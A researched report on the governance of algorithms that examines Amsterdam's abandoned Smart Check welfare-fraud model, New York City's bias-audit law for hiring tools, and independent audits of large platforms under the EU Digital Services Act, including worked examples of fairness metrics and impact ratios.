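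The score alone could not lead to a refusal. One employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, in another department, made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the score too readily.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused several problems. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their prejudices. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. The label was also far more common in the training data than among the people the model would screen. More than half of the training cases had it, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

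### Advice from experts and from recipients

The city assessed the project's effects on data protection, human rights and other areas. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on welfare, opposed Smart Check. City staff presented the system to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met it twice more. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. It also considered the system disproportionate, because the city would process everybody's data to find fraud in only about 3 per cent of applications. Smart Check was also meant to find honest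 mistakes, so that figure somewhat understates the share of applications the city was looking for.

The developers removed age and several other variables but went ahead with the project, and the council stopped taking part. *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council's role as crucial. The council did influence the design, but the city did not follow its main advice, which was to stop.

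### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city calculated the share of all applicants in each group that the model had wrongly flagged, and compared the groups. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across the groups.

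The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

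The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those from applicants with a Western one. They did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigation. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and a need for investigation, which the model had learned through other characteristics.

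After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city was confident enough to prepare a live pilot.

### Why one kind of equality can rule out another

The city had equalised one kind of error, but there are others. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants. In group A, 20 applications need investigation, and in group B, 40 do. A model finds 80 per cent of these in each group and wrongly flags eight other applications in each.

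| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 32 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 8 of 100 (8%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |

This model is fair by Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants who are wrongly flagged. But one in three flags is wrong in group A and only one in five in group B, so investigators would have less reason to investigate people flagged in group A. Group B is worse off by the last measure, because its members whose applications are in order are more likely to be investigated.

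The conflict arises because the groups need investigation at different rates. If *f* is the share of a group that the model wrongly flags and *c* is the share it correctly flags, then the proportion of flags that are wrong is *f* / (*f* + *c*). When *f* is the same for both groups, their proportions match only if *c* is also the same. The developers could make *c* the same by having the model find only 16 of the 40 cases in group B. It would then miss 24 cases in group B and four in group A, and the last row of the table would still be unequal.

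Smart Check's original model had the same difficulty. Lighthouse Reports calculated that it wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against the non-Dutch. But 39.6 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, which suggests bias against the Dutch. Reweighting narrowed the first gap and widened the second.

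These figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications in the data and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones needed investigation. If investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of that difference would not be real. None of the measures would show this, because they are all calculated as if the investigators' judgements were correct.

### The live pilot of 2023

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

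The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to send fewer people for investigation than caseworkers had, but it sent more, and the share of flagged applications that needed investigating barely changed. The comparison with caseworkers is rough because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had replaced their screening during the pilot, so there were no new caseworker results to compare.

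The extra investigations probably occurred because the developers had trained the model on data full of problem cases, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. They could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part, since the pilot had fairly few applicants in each group.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to work better than the old method, wrongly flagging fewer people, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is more convincing because they published the figures behind it. The two accounts are closer on bias than they seem, since Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told Guo and colleagues that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

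De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended in early November that it end the pilot. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

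### What the register showed and what journalists found

Before the pilot, the city entered Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, a public website where public bodies can describe the algorithms they use or are developing. The Dutch government set up the register in December 2022. According to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it listed 1,074 algorithms on 4 September 2025, 662 of them belonging to municipalities.

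Registration is voluntary, so coverage is uneven. Amsterdam had 66 entries and Breda had none, although journalists had found Breda using data without a legal basis to look for fraud in poor neighbourhoods. Amsterdam had opened its own register in 2020. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) criticised it for listing only three fairly uncontroversial systems and thought the most sensitive ones, in welfare and policing, were unlikely to appear. Smart Check is a counterexample, since the city registered it before using it on real applicants.

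But Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, does not explain why the city abandoned the project. The page lists the data the model used, the assessments the city made and the steps at which staff checked its output. It also states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. The city last changed the page in September 2025, almost two years after cancelling the project. The page marks Smart Check as out of use but gives no results from the pilot.

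In January 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked the city for documents, code and data under public records law. In other investigations they had fought for over a year to get such material, but Amsterdam released the code and documents immediately. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only the totals. Lighthouse Reports wrote in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, no one had used this arrangement before.

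The totals covered eight ways of grouping applicants, at three stages of the project, with the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could therefore apply fairness measures the city had not chosen and look at groups it had not examined. They found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that reweighting had widened the difference for full-time parents. The city later confirmed that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Before the pilot, De Zwart had warned the city in writing that correcting for migration background might leave other groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

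The journalists had much better access than Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested face analysis software from outside, but that access depended on the city's goodwill. They had to trust the city's totals, which they could not check against individual records. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, some results differed from its earlier ones, though the journalists found the differences too small to change the conclusions. Other cities have been less forthcoming. When Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline.

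### Whether to score applicants at all

The safeguards arguably worked. The team tested repeatedly for bias, knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias could not be corrected, and limited the pilot to a few months. The city then gave up a system it had spent years building. Microsoft, by comparison, does not publish how often its reviewers refuse a product.

Testing was a major reason for the cancellation. Publicity probably mattered less, because the journalists' findings appeared in June 2025, long after the decision. Politics also played a part. Groot Wassink told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council is a forum in Bovens's sense, because he had to answer to its elected members and they could question him. However, they first heard of the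 pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The cancellation also sent applicants back to a process that the city had found, in its own test, to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. A city concerned only with reducing discrimination would have had as much reason to change the caseworkers' methods as to stop the algorithm.

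The welfare recipients objected to the algorithm regardless of these results. They thought the city had worked hard on making suspicion fair but had never properly considered whether to score applicants at all. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said its members had "distrusted it from the start". She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork needed to keep a benefit and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart agreed. He thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI recommends on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it.

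A bias test cannot answer this objection, because it assumes that somebody will be flagged. An impact assessment could, if the people completing it were free to recommend doing nothing and somebody with power had to respond. Cath and Jansen had made a similar criticism of Amsterdam's first register, arguing that it made cities' use of AI seem normal without raising the question of whether they should use it.

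The objection shows that whether to score welfare recipients is a political choice, and in Amsterdam officials had largely made it before any politician or recipient could. It does not prove that scoring is always wrong, because caseworkers also decide whom to suspect, and their reasons are harder to inspect than a model's. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, whereas Amnesty International opposes using AI for such decisions.

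Courts can consider whether a system is justified, as one in The Hague did in 2020. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court ruled on the legislation behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy. But that case concerned a system the state had already introduced.

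Amsterdam's independent Court of Audit wanted politicians to take up the question earlier. In a 2023 report, it found that the city's rules for algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks. It also found that the city's executive was leaving others to make hard decisions about whether to use an algorithm, a point that Bagchi traces to Smart Check. In its formal reply of 10 October, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the executive accepted the criticism. It promised to require its approval for high-risk algorithms in future and to discuss with the city council how far bias could be excluded.

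That would leave the decision to people voters can remove, but it gives welfare recipients no formal part in it. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation found the arrangement was not working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) said it was preparing a replacement and would consult organisations representing recipients in the meantime.

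## New York City: compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

Amsterdam tested Smart Check for bias voluntarily, but New York City requires annual bias audits of certain software that employers use to screen job applicants. Employers must use an outside auditor and publish the results. The city council passed this requirement in November 2021 as *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), and enforcement began on 5 July 2023 after two delays. No other jurisdiction had yet required independent bias audits of commercial AI systems.

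### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give an applicant a score, category or recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

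- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- lets the output override a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human decision

An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview, and never lets it override anything else, can therefore use the tool without an audit. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Applicants cannot know how much weight an employer gives the score.

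### How the definition narrowed

The original law used the phrase "substantially assist or replace", but the council did not define it. The department published draft rules in September 2022 and received comments from employers, software vendors, law firms and advocacy groups. In December it issued a second draft that changed the definition of a covered tool "to ensure greater focus".

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 comments on the second draft. Civil society groups often asked the department to delete the test of substantial assistance, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies wanted to keep the test, and the department did. Vendors also asked for more exceptions and more control over audits. One hiring platform proposed letting companies use internal teams instead of independent auditors, but the department did not accept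 this. The researchers interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side, and the interviewees' accounts of the lobbying are partly second-hand. But the comments are public, and the department settled on the wording that companies preferred. Companies did not get everything they wanted, because the final rules of April 2023 widened the range of computing techniques covered, as the law firm Cooley noted in *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2023). This change has limited effect, however, since an employer using any technique can still avoid the law by giving the score less weight.

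### Who may audit, and what employers must publish

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The audit fee has not counted as such an interest, so the employer or vendor can commission and pay for the audit. The city does not license auditors.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of people of each sex and race the tool assessed, their results, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It need not cover age or disability. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics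 the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

### Selection rates and impact ratios

The main figures in an audit are selection rates and impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the number of its members whom the tool selects, divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The department's rules include an invented example of a tool that screens résumés. The table shows two of the example's seven racial and ethnic groups, including the one with the highest selection rate.

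| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

Black applicants' impact ratio is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on a group. The tool in the example passes, but it would have failed, with a ratio of 0.79, if it had selected 160 Black applicants instead of 170. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose a discrimination case, and one with a lower ratio may be able to justify its method.

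Local Law 144 adopts the calculation but sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. Once the employer has published that figure and met the other requirements, Local Law 144 allows it to keep using the tool. The city's Commission on Human Rights and the EEOC can act against discrimination under other laws, but the auditor does not have to report anything to them.

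The impact ratio also differs from the error rates that Amsterdam compared because it does not measure whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group.

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which means parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of these are men, the selection rate is 15 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women. The employer does not have to publish the impact ratio for these interviews, which is 0.33.

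### How missing data can hide a failure

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. The department's résumé example has 250 such applicants. The table shows how the result could change if some of them were Black, assuming that White applicants' selection rate stays at 51.7 per cent.

| The missing applicants | Black applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
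|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published result | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| 38 were Black, and the tool rejected them all | 428 | 170 | 39.7% | 0.77 |
| All 250 were Black, and the tool rejected them all | 640 | 170 | 26.6% | 0.51 |

The last row is the worst possible case and is very unlikely. The middle row is less extreme, since Black people made up 15 per cent of the applicants whose race was known, and 15 per cent of 250 is about 38. Just 22 rejected Black applicants among the 250 would bring the ratio below 0.8.

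The missing applicants might also have done as well as the others. If the tool had selected 17 of the 38, the ratio would hardly change. A reader of the published audit cannot tell which happened. The auditor may be able to narrow the range, because the tool's decisions on the 250 are known though their race is not, but the law does not require the auditor to publish a selection rate for these applicants.

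### Null compliance

In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The students had up to half an hour for each employer, and many found the search frustrating. Some employers had put the documents in a website's footer, and others had put them among privacy notices and diversity statements.

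It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of these employers were breaking the law, but the study does not show that. An employer without a published audit might:

- use no such tool
- use one but give its output too little weight for the law to apply
- have sent its notices by email, which the law allows
- have posted the audit where the students did not find it
- be using a covered tool without an audit
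- have obtained an audit and decided not to publish it

Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which without seeing how the employer makes its decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate the rate of non-compliance because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

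Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The researchers calculated that those fines could reach at most $547,500 a year. Some auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. This may mean that the tools treat groups fairly equally, or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

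The law was meant to work partly by letting applicants avoid biased tools. To do that, an applicant would need to find the audit, understand an impact ratio and have somewhere else to apply. The applicant would also need to know how the tool compares with the employer's human recruiters, but employers do not have to test their recruiters for bias. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they were biased too.

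### What 116 audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of these companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

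In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the others. The researchers calculated the worst case for each impact ratio, as in the last row of the table above, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, an assumption closer to the middle row. These figures show how many of the published ratios are too uncertain for a reader to rule out a value below 0.8, not how many tools discriminate.

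Even the published results were less favourable than the earlier study might suggest. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with what Wright and colleagues found, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of them), and an audit with a single low ratio counts towards the 53 per cent even if the rest are high. Some of the groups are also small, which makes their ratios unreliable. Auditors may leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so they often reported none for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

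The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a meaningful result. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on such data. In one case the auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so any differences between groups would be due to chance, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

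A more common difficulty was that auditors combined data from several employers. An employer that has never used a tool may rely entirely on other companies' results. One that has used it must contribute its own data, but these may be a small part of the total. If one company sets a much higher cut-off than the others and therefore rejects far more women, the combined average can hide the disparity. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies that used the same vendor, HireVue. This may have been legal, but readers could not tell how well the results in each audit described the employer that had posted it.

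Some companies nevertheless described their audits as proof of fairness, and two cases are fairly clear examples of audit washing. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the published version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

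Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring. The team published its data and code, however, so others can check the figures. The researchers left out one report because it disappeared from its website before they saved a copy.

### What auditors could see

The law requires an audit but gives the auditor no right to examine the tool. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

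Employers usually rent their tools from vendors, which hold much of the data. The law places duties on employers alone, partly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had to persuade vendors to release data, which the vendors resisted by citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be quite aggressive to get the data.

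The data were sometimes poor. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, as in the American population. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the rules do not allow. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, but a reader of a published summary would struggle to detect it.

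### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, so the comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of their calls were misdirected and never reached the department. The operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department received very few complaints in those two years and had not investigated why.

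The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company had posted the results. Nobody has yet proved these violations, and one company may account for several. The department had relied on outside researchers to identify the companies, taking their names from lists compiled by Cornell and the ACLU. Those lists covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and would have missed an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

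Wright and colleagues had thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that it could but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to send complaints to the right staff and track them, to check whether employers renew their audits each year, to consult the city's technology office, and to ask for interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 possible violations.

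These promises are the main change in enforcement so far. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect more investigations and higher penalties, and Timko and Schmidt gave similar advice. Both had a commercial interest, since DLA Piper advises employers on compliance and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law. As late as August, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement could become stricter if the department carried out the recommendations, and they mentioned no new fines. The city council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

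Even perfect enforcement would leave many tools unexamined, because the department cannot require an audit of a tool that falls outside the definition. It also would not stop an employer from using a tool with a very low impact ratio.

### The case for a weak first law

Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the law was well-intentioned but ineffective. One compared it to the first pancake, which is usually awful but has to be made before the others. On this view, the city could not have known which definitions and metrics would fail until somebody tried them.

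The law did produce new information. Researchers could compare 116 audits, and the comptroller could re-examine the department's work, only because employers had to publish their audits. Jacob Metcalf, who worked on both the Cornell study and the interviews with auditors, said, "We now know more of the failure points", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

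The law also created a market for AI auditing. Some firms test tools, and others prepare companies for audits, certify that auditors have worked properly or advise on how to reduce bias. While building software to automate the required tests, one firm, Eticas, found problems with the law's metrics, its demographic categories and the reliability of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe these problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* to help other cities and states.

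Some auditors said that clients had become more willing to discuss how they used AI, and that staff outside the technical teams had begun to take part. One auditor's clients first insisted that they must have supplied the wrong data, but eventually accepted the result. At least one employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York.

Most of these benefits go to researchers, auditors and legislators. Several auditors found advisory work more profitable than audits, which gives them a reason to keep clients happy. Nobody has shown that the law made hiring fairer. The published audits cannot settle this, because employers choose whether their tools are covered, and many audits lack the information needed to compare one year with the next. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a counterpart for 2024.

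### What later state laws kept

Later laws are the clearest test of the pancake argument, because they could have fixed the faults of the first. Instead, legislators have mostly dropped the compulsory outside audit.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibit using AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. They also forbid using postcodes as a substitute for such groups. Employers must tell employees when they use AI in these decisions, though in June the state postponed the detailed rules on how to do so. The Illinois law prohibits discriminatory results, which Local Law 144 does not, but Cunningham and Witt list no requirement for employers to audit their tools for bias.

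Connecticut's law, known as SB5, will apply to hiring tools from 1 October 2027. It draws on New York's law but requires notices instead of audits. An employer must give the tool's name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. Earlier versions would also have required employers to tell people about a right to opt out of having their data processed, and to give the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but legislators removed those provisions.

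SB5 does give employers some reason to test their tools. They cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider any testing they did to prevent bias. In New York, an employer that publishes a poor result mainly creates evidence against itself, whereas a Connecticut employer can test privately, correct what it finds and produce the results if somebody sues. Applicants will not see those results unless they are disclosed in a dispute.

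Colorado also chose self-assessment in its 2024 law on AI and consumer protection, which Gerchick and colleagues list among the measures that call for regular checks of hiring tools for unequal effects. As passed, the law let employers carry out the assessment themselves or pay a contractor, and it didn't require an independent auditor or a published result. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

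## The European Union: risk assessments and audits required by law

New York largely lets employers decide whether its audit law covers them, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) assigns its strictest duties by size. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. Every year these companies must assess the risks their services create for society, take steps to reduce them, pay an outside firm for an audit and publish the results. The European Commission supervises them and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

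The DSA applies to these companies whether or not they use AI, but much of it concerns the algorithms that recommend what people see. The largest platforms have had to follow it since August 2023. A second law, the AI Act, covers AI systems more broadly and requires some organisations to assess how a system may affect people's rights before using it. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it until December 2027.

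### The yearly cycle under the DSA

Article 34 requires a company to identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of its service, including its algorithms. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The article lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
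- negative effects on public debate, elections or public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

For each risk, the company must consider the influence of its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, advertising, terms of service and use of data. It must also consider whether people could deliberately manipulate the service. It has to keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request.

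Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It suggests many measures, including changing recommendation algorithms, verifying users' ages and labelling realistic fake images, but largely leaves the choice to the company. The Commission and a board of national regulators publish a yearly report on the most common risks and measures. The second report appeared on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released second report* (2026).

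Article 37 requires the independent audit. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years, and the fee must not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so this is a commissioned audit. However, the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, a right that New York's auditors lack. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company must carry them out or explain in writing why it will not.

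Article 40 gives people the company has not hired access to its data. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works. Vetted researchers can obtain internal data through the national regulator in the country where the platform is based, which is Ireland for X. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and if it objects, it must propose an alternative. Article 40(12) separately requires companies to let qualified researchers use data that is already public on the platform, such as posts.

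Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment, its measures, the audit report and its response to the auditor within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version.

On paper this meets all of Bovens's conditions for accountability, because the company must explain itself to a regulator that can question it, judge it and fine it.

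### How auditors give their verdicts

The auditor's verdict on each obligation can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is almost useless for comparing companies. In the first round, published in late 2024, Wikipedia was the only one of 19 platforms and search engines to avoid a negative opinion, according to Compact (2026). In the second, 19 of the 21 services that had published a report received a negative opinion. The exceptions were Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat.

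The verdicts on individual obligations are more informative. KPMG (2026) calculated that the share of positive verdicts rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. The rest were positive with comments, so the figures seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no verdict. Auditors often give no verdict when the Commission is already investigating, so the figures probably omit many of the most doubtful cases. KPMG is also one of the auditors, which is another reason for some caution.

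### What X's auditors concluded

X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting for its first audit. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the 19 audits in that round. Albert (2025) points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* that FTI was the only auditor to fail a company on its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) covers X for the year to August 2024. FTI found that X had finished its first risk assessment late, had not assessed each of its recommendation algorithms, and had no way of measuring whether its safeguards worked. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way of reducing risk, and expected it to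 consider as well whether leaving the posts up created risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was investigating the same duties and might interpret them differently. X hired BDO, an accounting firm, for the next audit. Of the 19 companies that had been through two rounds of audits by then, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress changed auditors.

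BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) also gives X a negative overall opinion, although BDO found no breaches. The opinion is negative because the Commission was investigating ten of the 75 obligations BDO listed, so BDO gave no verdict on them. BDO said that without those ten, the overall opinion would have been positive with comments. It passed X on 51 obligations, with or without comments. For the other 14, nothing had happened during the year that would put X's procedures to use, so BDO assessed only their design.

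BDO passed X on its obligations to explain recommendation algorithms to users and to protect children, both of which FTI had failed it on a year earlier. X may have improved, or BDO may have been more lenient.

### What the Commission decided

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The table compares the Commission's findings with those of the two auditors.

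| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design (Article 25.1) | Negative | No verdict | Breach |
| Searchable archive of advertisements (39.1) | Positive with comments | No verdict | Breach |
| Required contents of that archive (39.2) | Positive | No verdict | Breach |
| Researchers' access to public data (40.12) | Positive | No verdict | Breach |
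| Analysis of what influences systemic risks (34.2) | Negative | No verdict | Still investigating |
| Measures against systemic risks (35.1) | Negative | No verdict | Still investigating |

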